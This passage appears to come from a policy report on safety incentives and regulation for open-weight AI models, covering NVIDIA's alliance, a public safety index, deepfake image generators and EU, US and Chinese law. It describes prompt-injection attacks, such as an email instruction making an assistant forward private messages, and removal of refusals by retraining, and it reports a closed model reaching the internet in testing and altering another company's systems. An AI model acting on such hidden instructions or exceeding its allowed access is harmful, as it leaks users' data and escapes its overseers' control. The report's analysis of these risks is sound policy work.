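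By early December, NVIDIA had not named any widely used model whose public weights contain a fix from the alliance. Inflection's training went into its own product, and Scale's changes to Nemotron went into a set of tools. The next opportunity to include such a fix is Nemotron 4 Super, which NVIDIA plans to release in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* names Mistral, Perplexity, NAVER and Nous Research among its development partners. If the safety training from these projects goes into that model before release, every user will receive it.

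NVIDIA gains when open models spread, whoever develops them. Tom's Hardware notes that wide adoption would keep NVIDIA's chips and software at the centre of the industry, at a time when export controls were limiting the company's foreign sales and the price of renting its chips was falling in some countries. In December NVIDIA was waiting to complete its $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which would give it the main hub for open models as well as a family of such models and the chips that run them. Because Safetensors had been transferred earlier, the purchase would not include control of that file format.

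This interest gives NVIDIA a good reason to pay for safety work that nobody else will fund, but less reason to support work that might lead a developer to keep a dangerous model closed. The company's free tests may be sound, but someone else should decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### A public score for safety

The risk list behind Model Risk Bench also shaped the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on the same day. A public ranking could give developers credit for safety work that customers wouldn't otherwise notice. The index has one chart for open-weight models and another that plots safety against general ability, so a buyer can look for a model that does well on both.

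As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains, the index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. It measures the share of harmful requests a model refuses, $R$, and the share of harmless requests it answers, $C$, and gives more weight to refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals counted twice as much:

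$$S = \frac{2R + C}{3}$$

A model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, and one that got 90% of both kinds right would score 90. With these weights, safety training that raised $R$ by 10 points would improve the score as long as $C$ fell by less than 20 points. A company running a help desk might not accept that trade, so a high score won't always mean customers prefer the model.

Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without safety classifiers but tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include. The developer of an open model can therefore raise the model's score only by improving its built-in safeguards, not by publishing a better guard model. Open developers have less commercial reason to spend money on built-in safeguards, so this is probably the most useful incentive the index creates.

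The index tests models as released, so it gives developers no credit for safeguards that survive retraining, even though these matter for open weights. Its first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with weapons. It leaves bias, manipulation, data privacy and flattery for later versions, so Inflection's work on flattery in Pi would not count yet.

NVIDIA's part in the index raises a question about independence, because the company helped define the risks, publishes training to reduce them and sells chips to run the models being ranked. Artificial Analysis (2026) also names NVIDIA as a launch partner for its separate Cyber Index. Working with NVIDIA doesn't necessarily produce flattering results, since iAfrica reports that Gray Swan developed 12 new safety tests with the company and still ranked a Nemotron model as the most vulnerable to hidden instructions.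 A more ordinary danger is that developers will train for the four public evaluations, raising their scores more than they improve the safety of their models.

### Did the money wait for an incident?

The fourth prediction fits Safetensors and ROOST poorly. In both cases organisations shared the work before any event comparable to Heartbleed, and ROOST's founders committed money for several years. The closed developers' grants for open-source software also came four months before the attack on Hugging Face, although the memory of earlier software failures may have helped prompt them.

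The alliance fits the prediction only in its timing, since companies joined within days of an attack. The attackers were agents built on OpenAI's closed models, so the incident exposed no fault in an open model that the new members could repair. After Heartbleed, companies pledged cash to maintain a particular library, whereas the alliance's members mainly offered tools, some of which they already had. NVIDIA wanted to influence legislation as well as improve security.

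All three projects are well known because they attracted large companies, so they are a poor guide to joint safety work in general. There would be little record of an attempt that found no partners, or of a quiet agreement between two banks to share a filter. The cases show that competitors can cooperate on formats, guard models and tests without a crisis, but not how often such projects fail or how many incidents pass without anyone offering to pay.

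These projects also leave undone one of the least rewarding jobs, which is maintaining older open-weight models that companies still use. NVIDIA's lists of contributions include scanners, agent controls and guard models, but no programme for this work. A customer running DeepSeek's R1 can put PolicyLM in front of it and test it with PyRIT, but still has to find or pay for any repair to the model itself.

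## Image and video generators: a case where the people harmed are not the customers

The companies that shared safety tools in 2026 were mostly protecting themselves or their customers. But a woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video neither bought nor ran the model that made it, so she can't take her business elsewhere. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an externality, and Tsoy's model includes such harm only if it also hurts the firm.

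### The harm and the demand for it

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in August 2022. Users soon began training it further on photographs of particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models. People had downloaded these models about 15 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 that the researchers examined by hand, 96% depicted women.

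Most of these models are adapters, small files of extra weights that change what a larger model draws. Some makers said they needed only 20 photographs, and one tutorial listed a training time of 15 minutes. One person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The counts don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual, but many of the models had tags such as "sexy".

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, reported in January 2026 that it had found about 265 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. An increase that large implies that the charity found few such videos in 2024, and it also depends on how hard the charity looked. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites the charity's figure and traces most adult AI video to a few open-weight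 models.

Closed models can cause the same harm. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's Grok used its image editor to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour. But xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so critics could press the company, which was able to restrict the service.

Some of Civitai's customers requested harmful models. The site let users post bounties, paid in a virtual currency called Buzz, for models they wanted. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports that many requests were for models of real people, almost all women, and that at least one was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

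Makers earned little from tips. Hawkins and colleagues put the total for all models tagged "Celebrity" at roughly $1,500, or about four cents a model. Most makers evidently had other motives, so cutting off their tips would have changed little. But the site was a business and needed a way to take customers' payments.

### What the developers documented

Casper and colleagues reviewed the developers' documentation for six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Only the reports on FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, and Wan2.x, from Alibaba, mention selecting training data for safety, each in one to three sentences. Stability AI's reports on Stable Diffusion 1.x and Stable Video Diffusion don't mention it, and neither do Tencent's on HunyuanVideo or Lightricks' on LTX-Video. None of the reports mention tamper-resistant training, tampering evaluations, staged deployment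 or model provenance.

That is a worse record than the language models', but the reviewers chose these six because people misuse them. Kamachee and colleagues, whose study Casper also co-led, found much the same among ten video generators chosen by downloads. NVIDIA's report on Cosmos describes testers trying to make the model produce sexual content, but no report describes testing a model for such content after someone has retrained it. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had filtered and tested for adult content but gave no details.

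Five of the ten licences forbid non-consensual intimate imagery. Such a clause costs a developer almost nothing.

The safeguards a developer documents are a poor guide to how people use its model. Kamachee and colleagues searched for these ten models on Civitai and an archive of it. Alibaba reported filtering all of Wan's training data for inappropriate content, yet Wan accounted for 62% of the adult results and 41% of the others. Mochi 1, whose developer mentioned no safeguards, accounted for 0.7% of the adult results and 13.6% of the others. Outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba filtered badly or Wan is simply the better model for people willing to retrain it, because the company didn't answer the researchers' questions.

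Alibaba published one sentence about safety for its video models. For its language models, it published Qwen3Guard, along with a long technical report and a test dataset, all of which are useful to companies that deploy chatbots. Different teams did the work, which may partly explain the difference, but the difference is also what one would expect if Alibaba invests in safety where customers want it.

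Kamachee and colleagues suggest that developers also stay silent about their safeguards to avoid scrutiny. Describing safeguards gives critics something to examine, so unless someone requires disclosure, the developer that discloses more is likely to get more of the blame.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI once made a substantial fix for the sake of outsiders. Its first models were trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that included pornography and, as a researcher found in 2023, child abuse images. The company released the models with a filter that blocked adult images, but anyone who downloaded them could switch the filter off.

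For Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022, Stability AI removed adult images from the data before training. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual material.) Fortune (2022) described the choice as one between stopping people from generating children and stopping them from generating pornography.

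Many users were furious, and some accused the company of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Creative Bloq quoted one user who said the company had "nerfed" the model and another who complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". Mostaque replied that users could train adult content back in. He also said that removing something a model had learned was hard and that adding something was much easier, which agrees with the later experiments on filtering.

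Besides the filter, users objected that Stability AI had replaced the component that interprets their text with one that recognised fewer artists and celebrities. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* reported that the missing artists' names angered people most.

Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivatives of each version on Civitai. They report how many were tagged as adult and the ratio of these to other derivatives. The last column follows from those figures.

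| Version | Released | Adult images in the training data | Adult derivatives | Adult derivatives per 100 others | Other derivatives (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August to October 2022 | Included | 37,075 | 49 | About 76,000 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Filtered out | 186 | 20 | About 900 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not stated | 19,015 | 69 | About 28,000 |

The researchers treat version 2 as a success for filtering, but allow that changes to the model's design or the community's preferences may have contributed. The last column suggests that those other causes mattered a great deal. Version 2 had about 200 times fewer adult derivatives than version 1, but also about 80 times fewer other derivatives, so most of the drop came from people abandoning the model altogether. The fall from 49 adult derivatives per 100 others to 20 is better evidence that the filter itself discouraged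 adult use.

Users who rejected version 2 could keep using version 1. Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month around the start of 2025, more than two years after the filtered release. The fix therefore did little for the people it was meant to protect. Stability AI lost users because of it, and nobody who benefited from it could reward the company.

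Kamachee and colleagues infer from the way people use SDXL, Stability AI's next major model, that the company had gone back to training on adult images. The SDXL technical report doesn't discuss the matter. If they are right, the company's motive seems to have been commercial.

In July 2025 Stability AI tried prohibiting sexually explicit output instead. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies even to people who run the weights on their own machines. Civitai responded by withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). Civitai had to take the policy seriously because it is a publicly identifiable business, but people running the models at home could ignore it.

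### Who did act

Civitai made its first concessions in response to journalists. The day 404 Media published an investigation into abuse of Civitai's image generator, the site began blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. Users objected to a further filter on adult content, and they soon saw a notice that Civitai had found a potential new partner to run the generator and that adult images might return the next day.

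Payment companies had more effect. In 2025 they pushed Civitai into banning several kinds of extreme content and ending payments for depictions of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site's card processor still wasn't satisfied and stopped taking payments on 23 May. After that, users couldn't buy Buzz with a card or start a membership, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

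The day before the cutoff, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the company had days to comply. The update also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against sharing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed that week. Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities under the same kind of pressure.

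The payment companies weren't acting mainly for the victims. LA Weekly reported that Civitai's processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content whether or not it showed a real person. But Civitai kept its adult images and stopped allowing depictions of real people, including innocent portraits and fan art. By October 2025 it had two sites. Civitai (2025) described the new one as free of adult content and said it took ordinary card payments, while users could still make adult images on the old one with a separate currency.

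Payment companies had not always been so strict. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had earlier found that Stripe was processing payments for Civitai while refusing customers in the adult industry. A payment company can force a change within days, but only after it notices the problem and decides that the account isn't worth the trouble.

This pressure also works only on sites that need to charge people. After Civitai's ban, users organised to save more than 5,000 of the deleted models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where anyone could download them free. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but according to Kamachee and colleagues, it left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

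Sites did better where the law was clear. In data up to December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, though that may not be true of the site today. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with abusive models and got over 29,000 results. Some of the words are ordinary, so many of the results are probably harmless, but the researchers think a substantial number are not.

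The nonprofit LAION released a cleaned version of its training dataset in August 2024, eight months after abuse images were found in the original. Developers can use the cleaned data for new models, but models trained on the old data are still in use. Academics have also produced a training method that kept an image model from relearning adult content for up to 2,500 training steps. None of the ten video developers reported using a similar method.

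Legislators have begun to hold developers, as well as the people who spread the images, liable for the harm. Arkansas's Act 827, of April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue a developer that had no reasonable safeguards if someone used its image generator to make deepfakes. The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026. Of all the pressures on developers, such liability comes closest to making them bear the victims' losses.

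### Does it help to remove a model that people have already copied?

Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that all this came too late because Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wan will stay in circulation whatever anybody does. Many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if they can't find an easy tool. Kamachee and colleagues cite research on film and music piracy, in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the copies.

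The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can rent it, whereas there is no lawful way to get a fake nude of a classmate. A blocked user might therefore look harder or lose interest. Still, the argument about unskilled users seems right, so hubs and app makers matter more here than they do for threats from experts.

### How far the case carries over to language models

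Companies that deploy language models suffer some of the harm those models cause, such as bad advice to their customers, so they have a reason to want guard models. The early users of Stable Diffusion, however, were largely individuals who wanted as few restrictions as possible.

Other harms from language models are much more like deepfakes. When a criminal uses an open-weight model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is not the developer's customer, and the criminal won't ask for a safer version. The demand for uncensored language models is similar, though some of it is innocent.

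Some fixes also lose a developer more customers than others. Removing documents about dangerous pathogens drives away very few, while removing adult images drove away a good part of Stability AI's following. Removing hacking knowledge may be harder still, because attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the subjects where nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate the two. A developer that tried might end up with a model that programmers, who are among its best customers, didn't want.

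Many victims of cyberattacks have money and influence that victims of deepfakes usually lack. Visa, Capital One and Hugging Face can pay engineers, join alliances and get a hearing from legislators. A schoolgirl whose classmates have made fake pictures of her can do none of this. Until a card company became alarmed, the site that shared the models and the developers whose work they were built on had little reason to listen to her. But the rich victims have mostly protected their own systems, which doesn't make the attacker's copy of the model safer or help a small hospital that can't afford the same defences.

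## What the law asks of developers and deploying companies

If someone uses an open-weight model to help attack a hospital, the hospital can't bargain with the model's developer, but lawmakers can act on its behalf. They can require someone to make a fix, require whoever makes it to share it, or make someone pay for the damage. Europe, the United States and China have rules that do some of this, but none of these rules clearly requires a company that repairs a model's weights to publish the repair.

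### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and put them on the European market. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The second exemption matters more for safety, because these providers don't have to tell deploying companies about a model's limitations.

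De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that the act left "free and open-source" ambiguous. The Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models would lose the exemption if the term required published training data, but risky models might escape scrutiny if it covered anything with public weights. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, answered part of the objection in July 2025 guidelines. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use, or if it restricts companies once they have a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do.

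The exemption ends when a model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Özcan and colleagues note that the code of practice for these duties accepts that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release. It steers them towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

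OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model probably falls below the threshold. If the chips averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, its 2.1 million chip-hours of training come to

$$2.1\times10^{6}\times3600\times4\times10^{14}\approx3\times10^{24}$$

That is less than a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, so this law probably did not require OpenAI's tampering tests on gpt-oss. Larger open models released since then may well exceed the threshold.

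A company that trains somebody else's model further can become a provider too. Under the guidelines, this normally happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much the original used, it uses a third of the Commission's thresholds instead. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

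For the larger gpt-oss, a third of the original training would be 700,000 chip-hours, or about $2.8 million at $4 an hour. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. It also reports that the EU's AI Office expected very few companies that modify models to fall under the rules. Hardly any bank or travel agency will reach a third, and neither will people who strip out a model's refusals and republish it. The threshold measures how much training someone did, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is.

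The act also bans certain uses of AI. From 2 December 2026, the bans include systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply to open-source systems too, because the act's exemption for those systems has never covered prohibited practices. Under the act, a model becomes a system once someone adds parts such as a user interface. An app that undresses people in photographs is plainly a system, but it is less clear how far the ban applies to someone who only uploads model weights to a hub.

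### A duty to share security fixes

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to requiring companies to contribute back. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and devices that connect to something else. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if the component is open source. If it has developed a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation with them. Some of the embedded Linux firms shared fixes by choice to save themselves upkeep, but the act will require a router maker that repairs a flaw in Linux to share its fix with the maintainers.

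The law firm Addleshaw Goddard dates this duty from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), this reporting duty also covers open-source software stewards, such as foundations that support a project over the long term, as far as they take part in its development.

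It is unsettled whether any of this applies to model weights. The act defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* says that code generally means either instructions that a processor executes or instructions written in a programming language. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they are neither.

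There are also arguments that the act covers model weights. A chatbot that a customer installs can't work without its weights, and the manufacturer has to keep the whole product secure. The act also has an article on products that count as high-risk AI systems, so its drafters clearly expected it to cover some AI. The most likely reading seems to be that the act covers the finished product, while a bare file of weights may fall outside it. The Commission's final guidance, adopted in July 2026, leaves the overlap with the AI Act for possible later guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

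That answer matters because manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities in their products, including components, for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. If weights count, a company that sells a product built on an old open model would have to keep handling the model's security faults even after the developer stopped. This would be the first legal reason for anyone to maintain old models. Each company would have to look after its own product, though, and might repeat work that others had done.

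Even on a generous reading, many safety fixes fall outside the act:

- The fault has to be a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Hidden instructions that make a model leak data would probably qualify, while flattery or dangerous medical advice would not.
- Software that runs on a company's own servers is mostly out of scope, Orrick explains, because the customer never receives it. An exception covers remote processing that an installed product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for that software.
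- A manufacturer need not report a fault if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or if the component has no maintainer. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the same applies once the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes.

The last exception is a poor fit for open-weight models. Many have no maintainer once a newer model is out, and a company that has retrained its own copy may no longer depend on the developer.

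A developer that releases weights for free may be a manufacturer under the act if the release is commercial. Free software that earns its maker nothing isn't considered to be on the market. But a release counts as commercial if, for instance, the maker uses a software platform to earn money from other services. The income from complementary services that gives a cloud company a reason to improve a free model could therefore also bring that model under the act. In the Commission's view, merely offering optional paid support does not bring a model under the act.

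The act doesn't apply to people or companies that contribute source code to an open-source project they don't control. This should partly reassure a bank's lawyers when its programmers want to send a correction to somebody else's testing tool. If the bank publishes its own version instead, it becomes responsible for that version, although a free release with no commercial purpose would carry few duties.

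### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

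If a company builds a free software component into a product it sells and a defect in that component injures someone, the injured person can claim against the company but not against the component's developer. The deploying company therefore has a reason to filter a free model but no reason to publish the filter, as in Tsoy's game.

The same question about commercial activity arises here. An academic group that posts a model is very likely exempt. A chip maker that gives away models to sell chips is a harder case, and courts will have to decide it.

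Manufacturers also stay liable for a defect caused by a missing safety update, as long as supplying the update was within their control. A company that can still update its chatbot can't avoid liability by proving that the chatbot was safe on the day of sale. A developer whose weights are on thousands of private machines could argue that updating them was never in its control, so the rule probably burdens deploying companies most.

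Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. The hospital therefore could not use it to recover the cost of the attack. A patient hurt by the attack might be able to claim, but would first have to find out which model the attacker used and show that a defect in that model caused the injury.

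### American and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

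Neither law exempts open weights. California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers releasing weights. But the laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do, and don't prescribe any particular safeguard. They also impose no requirements on a company that adapts a frontier model using only a little computing. A developer can report only the incidents it hears about, and it may hear about few that involve downloaded weights.

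The federal government runs a voluntary safety review for new models and has published little about it. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review "apparently excludes" open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association, a start-up lobby. The campaign aimed to stop restrictions on Chinese open models and, in his view, went beyond that aim.

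Meta's models illustrate why MacCarthy finds the exclusion odd. During a security test, its closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the review excludes open-weight models, as he describes, Muse Spark 1.2 would skip it even though Meta could not recall the model after release. MacCarthy's account is an opinion piece about a secretive programme, so the exclusion needs better confirmation.

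China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to both open and closed models, as Özcan and colleagues note, and deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Unlike the Western laws, they require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem by means such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. Of these rules, this provision comes closest to requiring someone to repair a model.

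The duty applies to anyone who offers a service to the public in mainland China. The measures mostly don't cover developers that only publish weights or companies that use a model internally. "Illegal content" also includes political speech that other countries protect, so some of the fixes would be ones that companies such as Perplexity set out to reverse.

### A company that repairs its own copy

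Suppose a company in Munich sells an email assistant that customers install on their own computers. The company built it by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on business letters. Its testers find that an instruction hidden in an incoming email can make the assistant forward private messages to a stranger. The company retrains the model until this stops happening. Does the law require the company to tell anyone about the flaw?

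The AI Act doesn't require the company to report, because its training used far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The American state laws don't apply to a company of this kind. The Product Liability Directive doesn't require a report either, although the company may have to pay if a customer suffers a loss that the directive covers. Whether the Cyber Resilience Act requires a report depends on the facts.

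| What happened | What the company must do under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| It found and repaired the fault before 11 December 2027, and no attacker had used it | Nothing beyond its own repair |
| Attackers have exploited the fault in its product | Warn the national response team and ENISA within 24 hours of learning of it, give details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix |
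| It finds the fault after 11 December 2027, and the fault was already in Alibaba's model | Report it to Alibaba and share the fix, if weights count as a component and none of the exceptions applies |
| Its own training caused the fault | Repair it, but report nothing to Alibaba |
| Customers use the assistant only through a website | Probably nothing |

The fourth row is based on the compliance vendor Sorena's summary of the draft guidance. According to that summary, the vulnerability must exist in the component itself, not just in how the manufacturer combined it with other code. To check this for a retrained model, the company would have to run the same attack on Alibaba's original. It might find that the attack fails nine times in ten on the original but always succeeds on its own version. The guidance was written with code in mind and doesn't specify whether such a vulnerability counts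 as Alibaba's or the company's.

It is also unclear whether the company would have to hand over the new weights, the training examples or a description of the method. The examples may contain customers' letters. Alibaba could review everything it received and do nothing until its next model. Another firm using the same Qwen model would learn of the fault only if Alibaba or the company in Munich chose to tell it.

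If attackers obtained private messages, European privacy law may require a separate report to a data protection authority. The report would cover the leaked data, and filing it wouldn't get the fix to anyone else.

### People who test models from outside

A university group that finds the same fault has no duty to report it and little legal protection if it does. Because the group has the weights on a university computer, it at least avoids the most common problem with testing a closed model, which is losing an account for breaking the terms of service.

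A researcher who checks whether one of Stability AI's models still produces sexual images may be breaking the company's usage policy, even on a private machine. In many countries, it is a crime to produce an image of child abuse, even to prove that a model can make one. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting approved developers and child protection charities test models for this ability.

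Testing a finished product is legally riskier than testing its model. To find out whether a bank's guard model works, a researcher has to attack the bank's live chatbot. Since 2022, US federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and it isn't clear that coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous advice counts as security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who bypass technical locks to study generative AI. It thought most of their difficulties came from companies' terms of service rather than copyright law.

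The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a contact point and a policy for handling vulnerability reports. Testers will know where to send their findings, but companies could still sue them. The legal safe harbours De Gregorio recommends would cover developers that follow good practice, not the people who check their work. Outsiders have found many of the known faults in open models, and they would presumably look harder at deployed products if they had legal protection.

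### Where the duties should fall

One reason to put duties on original developers is that they work on a model before anyone else does. Only they can filter the training data, and a safeguard they add before release goes out with every copy. They also generally have the money and staff to do the work, as Williams and colleagues point out. There are few of them, and a regulator can deal with twenty developers much more easily than with thousands of companies that adapt their models.

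But a developer can't foresee everything people will do with its weights. De Gregorio argues that broad duties of care, such as those in the Californian bill SB 1047, burden open developers most, because they can neither see nor control how others use their models. Such duties would indirectly favour closed models. He would prefer regulators to test for specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing working attacks on critical systems, and control only those.

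Some critics say safeguards on open weights are pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that further training can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. His comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the developer of a closed model can notice the training and cut the customer off. The experiments on data filtering are a better answer to the critics, because the filtered models withstood a good deal of retraining.

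MacCarthy also thinks a government could ban a dangerous open model effectively, because most people get models from a hub or run them on a large company's servers, and a government can regulate both. This seems right for very large models, which few people can run at home. The argument is less convincing for small models, given how quickly users copied the deepfake models that Civitai deleted.

Unlike the developer, a deploying company knows who its customers are and how a wrong answer could harm them. With open weights, it can also examine and change the model, so it is better placed to find and fix faults than a company that rents a closed one. Placing duties directly on deploying companies would let a regulator act against a harmful modification without going through the original developer. Some duties make sense only for deploying companies. De Gregorio's example is watermarks, the hidden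 marks that identify AI-generated material. Anyone with the weights can often disable a watermark built into the model, so he would require watermarking from the company that runs the finished application.

Williams and colleagues list the difficulties of regulating deploying companies. These companies are numerous and varied, many are small, and compliance costs could drive some out of the market. Others might ignore the rules because they don't expect a regulator to notice. A company may also have weakened a safeguard without knowing it. A duty on deploying companies does nothing about a criminal with a private copy of the model. In one of the economic models, a weak safety standard for deploying companies alone could lead the original developer to do less on safety.

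A third approach is liability, enforced through the courts. It can cover harms that no regulator thought to list, and it leaves companies free to choose their own precautions. But it works only after someone has suffered damage and can trace it to its source, and tracing is particularly hard with open weights.

Williams and colleagues conclude that rules for original developers will be necessary and should cover the risks from later modification. They would add duties for companies that modify models only where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. One test they suggest is whether a company has reason to believe that its changes are likely to do so. This test would cover someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals, which the EU's one-third rule does not, but companies would be less certain in advance whether the rules applied to them.

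One proposal would require companies that modify models to record safety incidents and report them to the original developer. This would extend the idea behind Article 13(6) from security flaws to faults such as dangerous medical advice. The developer could use the reports when training its next model, but they would help companies still running the old one only if someone also had a duty to pass the reports on to those companies.
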